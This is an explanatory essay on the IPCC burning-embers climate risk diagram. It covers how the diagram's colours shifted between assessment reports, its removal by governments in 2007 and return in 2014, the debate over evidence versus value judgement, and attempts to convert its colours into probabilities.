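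Comparing purple between reports needs similar care. *After purple, will we be heading towards black?*, a summary by the campaign group Greenpeace, lists one change from earlier reports as all five embers now turning from red to purple. But the 2018 embers stopped at about 2.5 °C. The 2022 panel's best estimates for purple are above that temperature for unequal impacts and total global impacts, so the 2018 diagram could not have shown purple for either.

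Adaptation can change a result in the same way. The 2018 assessment of deaths and illness from heat assumed only the adjustments people make unprompted, and found risks from above moderate to high between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming. A 2022 chapter assessed the same risk under three levels of adaptation and found a range from moderate to very high. According to Marbaix and colleagues, the extra adaptation scenarios made it possible to identify the wider range.

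### Changed authors

The biggest general fall came between 2001 and 2007, when both the literature and almost the whole team changed. The new team may have been more easily alarmed, but we can't tell from the fall alone whether that mattered more than the change in the literature.

Later turnover among authors was just as high. The 2014 chapter had seven principal authors and the 2022 chapter fourteen, and only Brian O'Neill and Rachel Warren were on both lists. If the colours depended mostly on who the authors were, the embers should change erratically with each new panel. They mostly haven't, and the two that Zommers and colleagues call stable kept their colours through several changes of authors. Joel Smith, who led the 2001 chapter, was also first author of the 2009 paper that lowered the chapter's thresholds, so at least one of the original authors had changed his mind.

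Every panel knows what the last one published, and new authors may hesitate to move far from it. Stable embers are therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than they look.

### A check against 121 other embers

The database that Marbaix and colleagues published in 2025 allows a partly independent check. They calculated the median risk at each temperature from the 121 embers for specific risks in the 2018 to 2022 reports, leaving out the five reasons for concern and all cases that assumed high adaptation. More than half of the risks were undetectable below about 0.6 °C, and more than half were at least moderate by about 1 °C. The median risk passed from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2 °C in the regional embers and between 1.5 and 2.3 °C in the global ones.

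These bands are close to the 2022 panel's bands for unequal impacts (1.5–2.0 °C) and total global impacts (1.5–2.5 °C). Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge that some of the match may be chance. They also repeated the calculation with each chapter weighted equally, so that a chapter with many embers would not dominate, and got very similar results.

The 121 embers can't show whether the shift to lower temperatures since 2001 was justified, because they all date from the same few years. They do make it less likely that the 2022 panel was unusually alarmist, since many other groups of authors put high risk at similar temperatures. But the groups used the same method and much of the same literature, so they could still share a bias.

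The one comparison over time is of how steeply risk rises with warming. Marbaix and colleagues find that the average risk rises by roughly one level for each extra degree of warming near 1.5–2 °C, and a 2015 report under the United Nations climate convention had concluded the same from the 2014 embers. Averaging risk in this way requires a number for each colour. The steepness can stay the same even when all the colours move to lower temperatures.

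Asia, South America and small islands have no regional embers of their own, and Africa has only a few. The team for the Central and South America chapter drew a diagram for its second draft, then deleted it because it had trouble carrying out the elicitation. The team writing on mountains judged its evidence too thin for a diagram. Australia and New Zealand account for a large share of the regional embers at very high risk at 3 °C, which may reflect fragile ecosystems there or a different way of judging risk.

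These gaps could bias the median in either direction. Many of the missing places are poor and highly vulnerable, so adding them might make it redder. But most chapters include embers only for risks already identified as severe, which might make the median too red. The database has 54 embers for ecosystems and 6 for infrastructure, so "half of the risks" means half of those that someone chose to draw.

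### Telling learning from drift

An ember that is redder at 2 °C than it was in the last report suggests that a later panel, with more studies to read, judged 2 °C to be worse. It doesn't mean that a degree of warming does more harm than it used to. Differences of a few tenths of a degree from the 2001 diagram mean little because its steps were so coarse. A shift of a degree or more deserves attention, especially if the later report identifies the findings behind it.

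The world also warmed by about 0.19 °C between the 2014 and 2021–2023 reports, so the line for present-day warming rose while several colours moved down towards it. The 2023 synthesis report shows thin embers for 2014 beside thick ones for 2022, and the IPCC (2025) has released that comparison as a dataset. The pairs show how far each colour moved, but the reasons are in the chapters.

Separating the causes would take an experiment that no IPCC team appears to have run. A new panel would judge the old literature under the old definitions, then the old literature under the new definitions, and only then the new literature. With invented numbers, the results for one ember might look like this:

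| Panel | Literature | Definitions | Yellow to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 2.0 °C |
| New | Old | Old | 1.8 °C |
| New | Old | New | 1.9 °C |
| New | New | New | 1.4 °C |

The ember fell by 0.6 °C in total. Changing the experts lowered it by 0.2 °C, changing the definitions raised it by 0.1 °C, and the new evidence lowered it by 0.5 °C. In practice these effects would be harder to separate, because experts can't forget recent studies when they judge old ones. Two panels would also differ somewhat by chance, so it would take several panels to find out whether the 0.2 °C was noise.

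As a less demanding alternative, Marbaix and colleagues propose that future authors reassess risks that already have embers, using the same definitions and methods, and document any change they have to make. The database can link successive embers for the same risk, so researchers could then track how the temperatures changed and why. So far, only the five reasons for concern have a history over several assessment cycles.

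They mention one relevant official plan for the IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, an update of its technical guidelines on impacts and adaptation. They see this as a chance to treat adaptation more consistently. They also recommend embers for every region and a fresh look at ocean risks. The 2022 report largely carried over its ocean embers from 2018 and 2019. The database's website now has their draft online tool for collecting and combining experts' answers.

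## Why was the diagram missing from the 2007 report, and how did it come back?

The 2007 report revised the judgements on all five reasons for concern, but gave them only in words. Some of its authors had drawn an updated diagram and wanted it in the summary for policymakers. Governments left it out at a meeting in Brussels in April 2007, and the authors published it in a journal two years later. People who were there have since disagreed about why it was left out. Some say that governments with an interest in fossil fuels blocked an alarming picture, and others say that many people, including scientists, thought it relied too much on judgement. The evidence supports parts of both explanations, and also shows that the authors finished the diagram too late.

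### A figure that arrived late

In 2004 the IPCC asked the chapter's authors to update the reasons for concern. Early drafts had a placeholder for a diagram, according to Zommers and colleagues, and the draft that governments reviewed contained the 2001 one. The Australian government commented that an updated figure beside it would be more useful. The authors replied that they could defend their new judgements in words, but that a new figure would have to wait for the findings of the whole report.

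Mahony (2013) describes what happened next in *Epistemic geographies of climate change*, a doctoral thesis that draws on IPCC review comments and 13 anonymous interviews with scientists who had worked on the diagram. A small group of American authors decided over dinner to draw the updated diagram after all. By then it was too late to put it in the chapter, so they planned to offer it directly for the summary.

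This weakened their position. The IPCC normally sends a draft to experts, then to experts and governments together, then to governments alone. Reviewers had seen the new judgements as text, but not the new drawing. The summary is also supposed to condense the chapters, so a government that disliked the diagram could object that the chapter contained no such figure, without arguing about climate change.

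Resistance from the United States was already clear in the review comments. Sixteen governments sent 274 comments on the chapter, and the United States sent 39% of the comments and wrote 54% of the words. One American reviewer complained that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and wanted it deleted unless it was significantly rewritten. American reviewers also urged the authors to stop using the phrase "dangerous interference", although it comes from the treaty that the chapter had a mandate to address.

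### How a government can remove a figure

The best record of the Brussels meeting is *8th Session of IPCC Working Group II (WGII)* (2007), by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which sends writers to international environmental negotiations. The meeting had 366 participants, including nearly 50 lead authors who were there to explain the evidence. Delegates went through the draft summary line by line. They sent passages they couldn't agree on to informal talks or to a contact group, a smaller meeting of interested delegations, and then took them up again in the full session.

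Approval requires consensus, so a government that wants to keep a passage has to win over every objector before the meeting ends. If the delegates can't agree on new wording, the easiest way to finish is to delete the passage, which favors objectors who hold out.

For example, the United States asked to delete a list of the systems, sectors and regions that climate change was likely to affect most. Its delegate did not dispute the content, but said that other sections covered it and that there was little time. Saudi Arabia agreed. Germany, France, Canada, Sudan, Austria, South Africa, Japan and Switzerland all wanted to keep the list, and France objected to removing text at the request of one or two delegations, but the meeting removed it.

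The authors also have some power, because delegates are reluctant to approve a sentence that the scientists reject. In practice this let them block claims they thought were wrong, but didn't let them insist on ones they thought were right. For example, the draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to weaken this to "high confidence". The authors refused, called the challenge unprecedented in the IPCC, and asked the meeting to record a formal protest. The final text gives no confidence level.

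Time also ran short. The meeting was due to end on Thursday 5 April, but delegates didn't start on the last two of the summary's five sections until after 10 pm that night. They worked until 10 am on Friday, and the session closed that afternoon, 19 hours late. The contact group on a table of regional impacts first met after 8 pm on Thursday and spent two hours on Africa alone. Saudi Arabia, the United States and Brazil pointed out that there was no time for the rest, and on Friday morning the meeting dropped the whole table.

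Some deletions had little to do with politics. The draft contained a table of options for adapting to climate change, which the authors had included at the request of the United States. Germany suggested dealing with it later because time was short. The session's British co-chair, the scientist Martin Parry, proposed removing it instead, and the meeting agreed, although Chile objected.

### Two days in Brussels

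In the full session, Germany, Austria and Spain asked for the burning-embers diagram to be included. On Wednesday morning, the contact group on impact tables looked at a diagram similar to the one from 2001. Switzerland said it was too vague, while Italy supported it because policymakers already knew it. The United States asked for time to consider it and proposed putting it instead in the synthesis report, a short volume due in November that would combine the three main reports. Spain replied that the two documents had different readers and that the diagram belonged in the one under discussion. On Thursday the delegates agreed to leave it out.

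The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records nothing more about the diagram. The discussion took at most two days, and the decision came on the day the meeting was supposed to end. Mahony thinks the tight schedule prevented a fuller negotiation between the diagram's supporters and its opponents.

Delegates did approve another graphic, which listed impacts on water, ecosystems, food, coasts and health against warming of 1 to 5 °C. The contact group working on it met five times and went through at least eight drafts. The authors added a column showing which chapter supported each entry. Delegates cut some of the numbers, two boxes on future emissions and warming, and a box on large one-off events, which the United States had also wanted to move to the synthesis report.

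The difference seems to be that delegates could change the table one entry at a time. When Russia objected to "major" extinctions above 4 °C, the meeting changed the word to "significant" and moved on. An ember has no separate entries to change, so a government that thinks the red begins too low can only ask the authors to move it. The authors can't do that in a meeting without abandoning their reading of the evidence.

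The 2007 report had a few charts with ember colours, but none showed the five reasons for concern. Zommers and colleagues point to one in the ecosystems chapter, showing how risks to ecosystems grow with warming, and a simpler version in the Technical Summary, which is longer and more specialised than the summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters and the Technical Summary without approving every line, so a coloured chart there faced much less scrutiny than one in the summary for policymakers.

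### The words pass in Valencia

Governments met in Valencia, Spain, from 12 to 17 November 2007 to approve the synthesis report, which could have included the diagram. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007), the American delegation opposed much of the section on the reasons for concern, including its wording. This suggests that the United States objected to more than where the diagram appeared.

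A contact group chaired by delegates from New Zealand and Mauritius met seven times in four days on that section alone. The United States argued that the section didn't fit the outline that governments had agreed in 2004 and questioned whether the group had a mandate to discuss it. It also objected that "key vulnerabilities", the concept the authors used to pick out the most serious risks, was new, complicated and not robust enough. Austria, Germany, Belgium and the United Kingdom defended the section.

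The text survived after many small changes:

- A statement that poor, low-latitude regions face the "greatest" risk became a statement that they face "greater" risk.
- The heading on large one-off events lost the words "long-term and irreversible impacts", at the request of the United States.
- South Africa wanted to record that confidence about the risk to threatened systems had risen "from medium to high". China objected, and the approved text records only that confidence had increased.
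- China had a qualification about corals copied in from the April summary, which allowed for the possibility that they might adapt to heat.

The United States didn't win every argument. It tried to remove the word "especially" from the phrase "especially vulnerable", but the authors kept it by explaining that it only meant "more than others". The section also kept its reference to Article 2 of the climate convention, which covers dangerous interference. The United States and Saudi Arabia had gotten that reference removed from the summary in Brussels.

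Governments therefore approved a statement that all five reasons for concern were stronger than in 2001, which the updated diagram would also have shown. The text had advantages over the diagram because the authors had developed it in the chapter, delegates had four days to work on it, and each objection could be met by softening a phrase.

Belgium also asked for a figure showing the old and new reasons for concern together. The authors replied that it would be difficult to produce. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin doesn't give their reasons. Some of the chapter's authors had drawn an updated diagram by April, but it still hadn't been through review, and the synthesis report had its own writing team. Either fact may explain the reply.

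The delegates agreed to use the ecosystem chart from the Technical Summary instead, on the grounds that it covered the same point. But the chart left out the diagram's other concerns, which include heatwaves, unequal impacts and the collapse of ice sheets. The chart may not have reached the summary either. The Bulletin describes all eleven of the summary's figures, and none is about ecosystem risk.

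### The journals object too

The authors then tried to publish the new embers in a journal. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the paper, but the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2009. This is the paper by Smith and colleagues whose temperatures the previous section compared with those of 2001.

According to Mahony's interviews, reviewers at the first two journals criticised the work as subjective. They asked for clearer links between the evidence and each decision, and for stronger support for the decisions. Journal reviewers don't represent countries that export fossil fuels, so their comments are good evidence that the worry about judgement was more than a pretext, though they don't show what motivated the governments.

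### Who blocked the diagram?

The accounts disagree about who opposed the diagram and why.

| Account | Basis | Who objected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Negotiations Bulletin | Observers' report, April 2007 | Switzerland; the United States wanted it elsewhere | Too vague (Switzerland) |
| Press reports | Interviews with lead authors, February 2009 | Officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia; some scientists | Too unnerving (governments); too vague or subjective (scientists) |
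| Stephen Schneider's memoir | Recollection, 2009 | The same four governments; some scientists | Dependence on fossil fuels (governments); too subjective (scientists) |
| Zommers and colleagues | Review by IPCC authors, 2020 | Unnamed people | Too much expert judgement |

The account of four governments opposing the diagram comes mainly from 2009. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* quotes a post by the *New York Times* journalist Andrew Revkin in which the authors name officials from the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents. *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009), a short press article from the same month, adds that some scientists had found the coloured bars too vague or subjective, and some governments too unnerving.

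Schneider, a climate scientist and one of the two or three people most responsible for the chapter, named the same four governments in his memoir. In the passage Mahony quotes, he called them big producers of fossil fuels that also depend on them, and wrote that many delegates from Europe, Canada, New Zealand and small island states had demanded the diagram. His wording is very close to Revkin's, and Revkin had interviewed him, so both accounts may rest largely on his memory. He was well placed to know what happened, but he had also lost the argument.

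The 2007 record confirms only part of this. It describes the United States trying to move the diagram out of the summary, but doesn't mention China, Russia or Saudi Arabia in connection with the diagram. That is weak evidence that they said nothing about it, because the entry covers two days in a few sentences and delegations also settle things in private talks that go unreported. China and Saudi Arabia resisted similar material throughout the week, including confidence levels, estimates of economic damage and links between impacts and future emissions.

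The four governments may all have disliked the embers, but they didn't act as a bloc that week. Russia joined China and Saudi Arabia in opposing the emissions scenarios, but it argued for keeping the reference to dangerous interference when the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete it. Russia also wanted to keep a map of future water supplies that other governments were trying to remove.

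The motives are harder to establish. Schneider thought the complaint about judgement was an excuse, because governments had approved the 2001 diagram, which relied on judgement just as much. He told Revkin that "it also was a judgement and this was just an update". His argument is strong against any government that had accepted the first diagram without complaint, but weaker against the United States, whose reviewers had already questioned whether the evidence behind the 2001 chapter was good enough to inform policy.

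Mahony doubts that economic interests fully explain the objections to the diagram. He argues that US officials were following a long-standing habit in American politics of trusting numbers and keeping value judgements out of scientific documents. Switzerland's objection gives his argument some support, since Switzerland isn't a fossil-fuel producer and pushed for more detail on climate impacts at other points in the same meeting.

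The American delegation's conduct in Valencia suggests that its worry was not only that the picture was vague or subjective. The delegates could have accepted the section as text without a figure, but they questioned whether it should be there at all and tried to take "irreversible" out of its headings. In April they had suggested putting the diagram in the synthesis report, but nothing came of this in November, when Belgium asked for a figure.

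The diagram was probably left out for a combination of reasons. Some governments, of which the United States is the best documented, didn't want a vivid picture of rising danger in the summary. They could object to the judgement involved in the diagram, as some scientists did, and argue on procedural grounds that it had been drawn too late. Because the summary required consensus, they didn't need to persuade anyone else. The published record doesn't show which of these arguments decided the matter on that Thursday.

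### The return in 2014

The diagram came back in the 2014 report, in both the chapter on key risks and the summary for policymakers. Governments approved the summary in Yokohama, Japan, that March. By then, the chapter's authors had dealt with most of the complaints from 2007.

The figure was in the chapter, so nobody could object that it had no basis there, and an earlier version had appeared in the 2009 paper. The common colour definitions and the list of 102 key risks, both new in 2014, answered the complaint that the diagram was vague. The colours still depended on judgement, but delegates could now find out what red meant and where it came from.

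American officials had tried to keep the embers out of a summary in 2007, but the Obama administration, which took office in 2009, was more interested in climate change than its predecessor. In 2010 the economist Gary Yohe published an American version of the diagram, with a sixth ember for risks to national security that he had put together with the Department of Defense. Mahony reports that John Holdren, the president's science adviser, showed Obama the paper.

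The methods improved and the government in Washington became friendlier in the same period, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the diagram's return. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the diagram, because a team of experts can supply better methods but not a friendlier government.

Since 2014 the embers have regularly appeared in IPCC summaries. Governments approved them in the 2018 report on 1.5 °C, the 2019 reports on land and the ocean, the 2022 volume on impacts, and the 2023 synthesis report.

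### Charts that failed without any colours

Governments can also reject charts that don't rest on expert judgment. One example is a map of how much river runoff would change around the world by the end of the century, based on the average of 19 studies. In Brussels, Algeria, China, Ghana and Mali questioned the first version because it showed a large percentage increase in the Sahara. This was misleading because a small absolute change looks large in a place with almost no water. The authors brought back a version in millimetres per day. Mali still wanted to delete it, many others wanted to keep it, and the summary appeared without either version.

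The map came up again in Valencia. The Netherlands called it the most important figure in the summary, and Australia warned that withholding it would have a "devastating implication" for the IPCC's credibility. Saudi Arabia, India, China and the United States opposed it. They argued that it wasn't in the summary approved in April, although that was because it had been deleted. They also argued that experts hadn't reviewed it, which the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, denied. Governments moved it to the longer version of the synthesis report, where far fewer people would see it.

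The best-known later case came in April 2014, two weeks after the embers returned, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on cutting emissions. The draft contained charts that divided the world's emissions among countries grouped by income. The charts added up emissions data using the World Bank's income groups, and no expert panel had judged how serious anything was. Governments deleted the charts from the summary, but they stayed in the underlying report.

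The problem was how to group countries. Governments were preparing for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement of 2015, and one of the hardest questions was which countries should have to cut their emissions. The old division was between rich and developing countries. A chart showing fast growth in emissions among upper-middle-income countries, such as China, suggested a different division, and some of those countries didn't want the IPCC to endorse it.

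The embers avoid this problem because they don't name anyone. They show risk against global temperature, and even the ember for unequal impacts shows how unevenly the harm falls without listing the countries that caused it. This may be part of the reason why governments in Yokohama accepted a chart that relied heavily on judgement, while governments in Berlin rejected charts of data with bars that included their own emissions.

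### The IPCC in 2026

The approval procedure is the same today, but fewer governments may take part in it. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC. The US wrote more than half of the text of government comments on the 2007 chapter, and after withdrawing it would have no seat when delegates next approve a burning-embers diagram. Its absence would remove a possible objector, but the summary would also lack the agreement of the world's second-largest emitter, and much of the diagram's authority comes from the claim that every government in the room accepted it.

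The remaining members have been arguing about when to finish the volumes of the seventh assessment, and they failed to agree at successive sessions in 2024 and 2025. Many wanted the volumes ready for 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement, but others said this would leave too little time, especially for scientists and reviewers in developing countries. A new set of embers can inform that review only if the report containing it comes out first.

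## How much of the diagram is evidence, and how much is value judgement?

Research can estimate how many people a heatwave would kill at a given level of warming, but it can't settle how many deaths make a risk "high", or how to compare those deaths with the loss of a coral reef. The people who drew the diagram accept this. One of them told Mahony that in 2001 the team was "looking at the evidence and then using value judgements". The dispute is about how much the value judgements affect the colours, and whether scientists should make those judgements.

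### Choices that data can't settle

Someone has to decide which risks get an ember. Large one-off events became a category in 2001 mainly because one member of the team worked on tipping points, where gradual warming sets off an abrupt change. Without that person, the team might have drawn four embers instead of five. The 2010 American version added national security because defence officials were already worried about it.

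For its 2007 report, the IPCC tried to set out what makes a risk serious. The first draft of the chapter had six criteria. The second added a seventh, the distribution of harm, and put "importance" in quotation marks. The table paraphrases the published criteria and, for each, adds a value choice it leaves open.

| Criterion | What makes a risk more serious | A value choice it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
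| Magnitude | More people or land affected, or worse damage | Whether to count money, lives or species |
| Timing | Harm that comes soon or suddenly | How much a harm centuries away should count |
| Persistence and reversibility | Harm that lasts or that nobody can undo | Whether a small permanent loss is worse than a large temporary one |
| Likelihood and confidence | Harm that is more probable | How much to fear an unlikely disaster |
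| Potential for adaptation | Few workable ways to adapt | How much disruption people should have to accept |
| Distribution | Harm that falls unevenly | How much extra weight the worst-off should get |
| Importance of the system | A system that people depend on or value | Whose idea of importance to use |

In its chapter, the IPCC called some criteria "largely factual", including magnitude, timing and persistence. It classed equity, attitudes to risk, and the uniqueness and importance of a system as normative, meaning that they depend on values. It also acknowledged that choosing which factual criteria to use is partly a normative decision.

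The timing of harm shows how hard it is to separate evidence from value judgement. Ice shelves melting over the next one or two centuries could commit the world to losing the West Antarctic ice sheet over a much longer period. Glaciologists can estimate when that loss would happen, but how much people alive today should care about it is a value judgement.

The authors applied only the first six criteria, leaving out importance. Smith and colleagues explain that they considered importance a subjective judgement for decision-makers, and thought that making it themselves would come too close to prescribing policy. The chapter gives the example of two equally large mountain snowpacks, one of which supplies water to many people downstream and the other to few. Most people would call the first more important, but someone who cares mainly about wildlife might not.

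Leaving out the criterion of importance only partly kept value judgements out of the diagram. Giving "unique and threatened systems" their own ember already assumes that unique things matter more than common ones. The authors did apply the distribution of harm as a criterion, and that raises equally hard questions about fairness.

Each ember also puts different kinds of harm on one scale. Smith and colleagues write that no single measure could describe the impacts within even one ember, so the experts used their judgement to combine several. They didn't combine or rank the five embers, because they thought an objective ranking was impossible.

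In the 2001 diagram, the yellow part of the ember for total global impacts is labelled "Positive or negative market impacts; majority of people adversely affected". In other words, a little warming might raise the world's income while leaving most people worse off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one billion rich people gain $300 billion a year and four billion poor people lose $200 billion. The world is $100 billion richer, but four out of five people are poorer. Each rich person gains $300, which is 0.6% of an income of $50,000. Each poor person loses $50, which is 5% of an income of $1,000. Experts who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about the ember's colour, because one who adds up dollars would leave it white, while one who counts people or compares shares of income would colour it.

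### White, green and blue

The 2001 palette came from a "traffic light" chart that the researchers Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart published in 1991. Green gave way to amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and to red at 2 °C. The IPCC team tried running each ember from green to red but rejected green because it suggested safety, although another author recalled that it was also less attractive. The white that replaced it officially meant "no or virtually neutral impact or risk", which is close to what green would have meant. The choice depended on how the team wanted readers to feel about the bottom of the chart, which climate studies could not determine.

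One draft had blue at the bottom of the ember for total global impacts, because some economic studies found net gains from the first degree or two of warming. The team removed the blue because other studies found losses from the start. Showing either gains or losses would have favoured one set of studies, so white was a reasonable compromise, but it hid the disagreement.

An economist on the 2001 team told Mahony that the team made the diagram somewhat redder than agreed because everyone was tired of arguing and assumed nobody would take it seriously. He was recalling, a decade later, an argument he seems to have lost, and other authors called the color placements very conservative. The team kept no systematic record, so nobody can check who is right.

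### Why the chart looks more exact than it is

Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, argue that the diagram owes its influence partly to conventions it shares with other images. Red has a long association with danger. The diagram's creators ordered the columns for visual appeal, so that the start of the yellow climbs diagonally from the second column to the fifth. Mahony and Hulme compare this diagonal with the rising lines of famous climate graphs, such as the "hockey stick" chart of past temperatures. They also think the diagram gained authority by representing an expert consensus.

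Some of the diagram's apparent precision came from its format. A chart with a temperature scale needs a temperature for every colour change, but in 2001 there were few studies of impacts to base one on. One author showed Mahony on a printed copy which areas had a few data points behind them and which had none, though both looked the same in the finished diagram.

The layout may also have contributed, because the 2001 embers stood beside a graph of projected temperatures with the same scale. Someone who has just read a number off the graph could easily read the embers the same way.

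One of the diagram's authors said they had "skilfully blurred" the colours so that nobody would treat a particular temperature as the dividing line between good and bad. Within three years, two climate researchers had turned the blurred edges back into exact temperatures for use in a calculation.

Mahony and Hulme accept that the diagram relies on judgement. They write that a perfectly objective assessment of climate risk "would be impossible" and that the scientists who made it were right to admit this. They object to the "opacity of what exactly is being represented". This was a fair criticism of the 2001 diagram, but it is less true of the current one, which has common definitions, confidence marks and a fuller record of how the experts reached their answers. Mahony and Hulme interviewed 11 scientists who had worked on the diagram but no readers, so their evidence can show where the design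 came from but not how much it persuaded anyone.

The diagram is still partly opaque, because the confidence dots don't show how much a transition depends on what the panel considered severe. A panel whose members share similar values could give a transition high confidence even though a panel with different values would place it elsewhere after reading the same studies.

### Objectivity in the United States and Germany

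Governments also disagreed about what an objective chart would look like. In *Climate change and the geographies of objectivity*, Mahony (2015) argues that objectivity is "situated within particular cultural and political formations", so a chart can count as objective in one country but not in another. The evidence in his thesis is mostly comments by government reviewers on drafts of the 2001 and 2007 chapters.

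An American reviewer of the 2001 draft called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and worried that a chapter meant to inform policymakers would end up recommending policies. A German reviewer thought the chart wasn't alarming enough, because it seemed to show serious harm starting only after another degree or two of warming, when corals were already bleaching and glaciers shrinking. "The beginning is here already", the reviewer wrote, and added that a black-and-white photocopy would make the risks look even smaller.

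Mahony explains the difference using the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who compares how countries use science in politics. In her account, American officials and courts distrust each other's motives and treat numbers as neutral, so an expert's unquantified opinion seems biased. German institutions try to reach objectivity by including every relevant viewpoint. The precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on early signs of harm before anyone has proved it, also developed in German environmental law.

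This explains some things that economic interest doesn't, such as why American reviewers objected to the word "dangerous" as well as to particular findings. But the evidence is only a small number of comments from two countries, and nobody knows who wrote most of them. One prominent American reviewer of the 2007 report, Indur Goklany, had written a book against the precautionary principle, and a few people like him could set the tone of a whole country's comments. The German complaint was mostly about where the colours should change, which is an argument about evidence as much as about objectivity.

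Other comments don't fit a split between America and Europe. A sentence in the 2007 draft said that ethical, moral or religious arguments may inform value judgements. France wanted it deleted because an IPCC report "should deal with scientific knowledge only", and the United States wanted most of it deleted too. China and Finland praised the authors for writing that science alone can't define dangerous climate change.

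A graph in the same draft marked the European Union's 2 °C limit as a threshold for danger. Australia objected that the limit was partly political, and the authors agreed. They kept the line where it was and renamed it a "representative threshold of 1.4 °C", measured from 1990. This made the graph look more neutral, but the label no longer showed that the limit was the EU's judgement.

### The case for leaving the judgement in

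That episode supports the main argument for including expert judgement in a chart, which is that somebody has to decide whether the harm at 2 °C is serious even if the chart leaves that judgement out. If the scientists only list impacts, a minister or an adviser will have to weigh a fall in crop yields against a loss of species, despite having read far less about either than the scientists have.

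The argument for letting scientists judge severity is strongest where the judgement depends on technical knowledge. A minister may not know that losing a reef also means losing its fisheries, or that an ice sheet won't regrow in any period that matters to a government. The argument is weaker on pure questions of value, such as how much a poor farmer's loss should count against a rich country's gain. Scientists have no special authority on those questions, and voters can't remove them if they get the answers wrong.

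The IPCC judges the level of risk and leaves governments to decide what counts as "dangerous". The caption of Smith and colleagues' 2009 diagram warns readers not to treat the colours as a definition of dangerous interference. This separation is hard to maintain in practice. *Threshold, budget and deadline*, an article on climate targets, notes that the IPCC has never explicitly prescribed a temperature limit, but argues that the embers diagram played a critical role in establishing the idea of one.

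Defenders can also point out that a published judgement is easier to challenge than a hidden one. For example, a critic who thinks the land report's limit of 1 million people for a moderate risk is too low for a planet of 8 billion can ask how a higher limit would change the colours. This defence works less well for the five reasons for concern, because their definition of red contains no numbers to challenge.

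The text that governments preferred in 2007 contained the same judgements. According to Smith and colleagues, confidence had increased that warming of 1 to 2 °C above 1990 levels posed "significant risks to many unique and threatened systems". The words "significant" and "many" express judgements, as the colour red does in the diagram. A critic who rejects the diagram as subjective should reject that sentence too. The diagram is more vivid, though, and it uses the same red for a dying reef and a failed harvest, while a sentence can state its reasons.

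### Testing both sides on one transition

The two sides disagree most about the move from yellow to red, because that is where harm becomes "severe and widespread". For example, two panels might read the same studies of an invented risk that harms 0.8 million people at 1 °C of warming, 3 million at 1.5 °C and 12 million at 2 °C. If one panel starts red at 1 million people and the other at 10 million, drawing straight lines between these points puts the change at about 1.05 °C for the first panel and 1.9 °C for the second, a difference of more than 0.8 °C.

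Better data would also move the colours. If new research halved all three estimates, the panel with the lower threshold would move its transition from 1.05 to about 1.3 °C. With enough research, experts would agree on how many people would be harmed, but the two panels would still place the transition at different temperatures.

The size of that gap depends on how fast the harm grows. If the number harmed jumped from 0.8 million at 1 °C to 30 million at 1.5 °C, the two panels would put red within about 0.15 °C of each other. So value judgements matter most for harms that build up gradually, such as economic damage, and least for risks that get worse abruptly. The loss of warm-water corals is probably abrupt in this way, since the IPCC expects most of the remaining reefs to be lost by 1.5 °C, and people with very different ideas of a severe loss would choose similar temperatures.

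The IPCC's ember for total global impacts turns from yellow to red between 1.5 and 2.5 °C, with medium confidence. The table sorts some possible disagreements about that transition.

| Disagreement | Would more data end it? |
|---|---|
| How much crop yields fall at 2 °C | Mostly |
| Whether the first degree of warming raises world income | Mostly, once people agree how to put a price on things without one |
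| How well people will adapt | Partly, because it also depends on what governments choose to spend |
| How strong the evidence must be before a risk counts | No, but strong enough evidence would satisfy everyone |
| Whether gains in rich countries cancel losses in poor ones | No |
| How much harm in 2300 counts today | No |
| How many people, dollars or species make a harm "severe" | No |

The American and German reviewers disagreed partly about how strong the evidence must be. For threatened systems, that disagreement is now largely settled, because the damage is visible enough to meet the stricter standard. The last three rows remain unsettled, and another twenty years of research wouldn't settle them.

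A panel could at least separate evidence from value judgement by having governments decide how much harm counts as high before scientists estimate the harm at each temperature. The land report's panel came close, because it agreed on its thresholds before judging any embers, but its own members set them rather than governments.

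## Can the colours be turned into numbers?

The embers give risk levels in words, so anyone who wants to calculate how risky an emissions path is, or the average risk at 2 °C, has to convert those words to numbers. In 2004 the climate researchers Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider used the 2001 embers to calculate a probability of "dangerous" climate change. More recently, researchers have scored each colour from 0 to 3 and averaged the scores over many embers.

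### A probability of danger

The 2004 article, in *Science*, started from the temperature at which each of the five embers turned red. Mastrandrea and Schneider assumed that whenever warming passes one of these temperatures, the probability that the change is dangerous rises by 20 percentage points. As a formula:

Probability that a warming of T is dangerous = (number of embers that are red at T) ÷ 5

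Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, give a median threshold of 2.85 °C above the temperatures of the time, with a 90% interval from 1.45 to 4.65 °C. The median is about 3.45 °C above pre-industrial levels. The 2.85 °C figure matches the average midpoint that Zommers and colleagues quote for the 2001 embers. This suggests that the Zommers average is also measured from about 1990 and that the embers have kept moving to lower temperatures since 2007.

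The probability describes how likely humanity as a whole is to regard the warming as dangerous. It rises as the world warms because more people see a limit they care about being passed.

The same formula works on the 2022 embers, but the result depends on where in the blurred band an ember starts to count as red.

| Warming above 1850–1900 | Probability if red starts at the best estimate | Probability if red starts at the end of the transition |
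|---|---|---|
| 1.0 °C | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5 °C | 40% | 40% |
| 2.0 °C | 100% | 60% |
| 2.5 °C | 100% | 100% |

Both columns use the same panel's judgements. At 2 °C, the choice of starting point alone moves the probability from 60% to 100%.

### From a threshold to a policy

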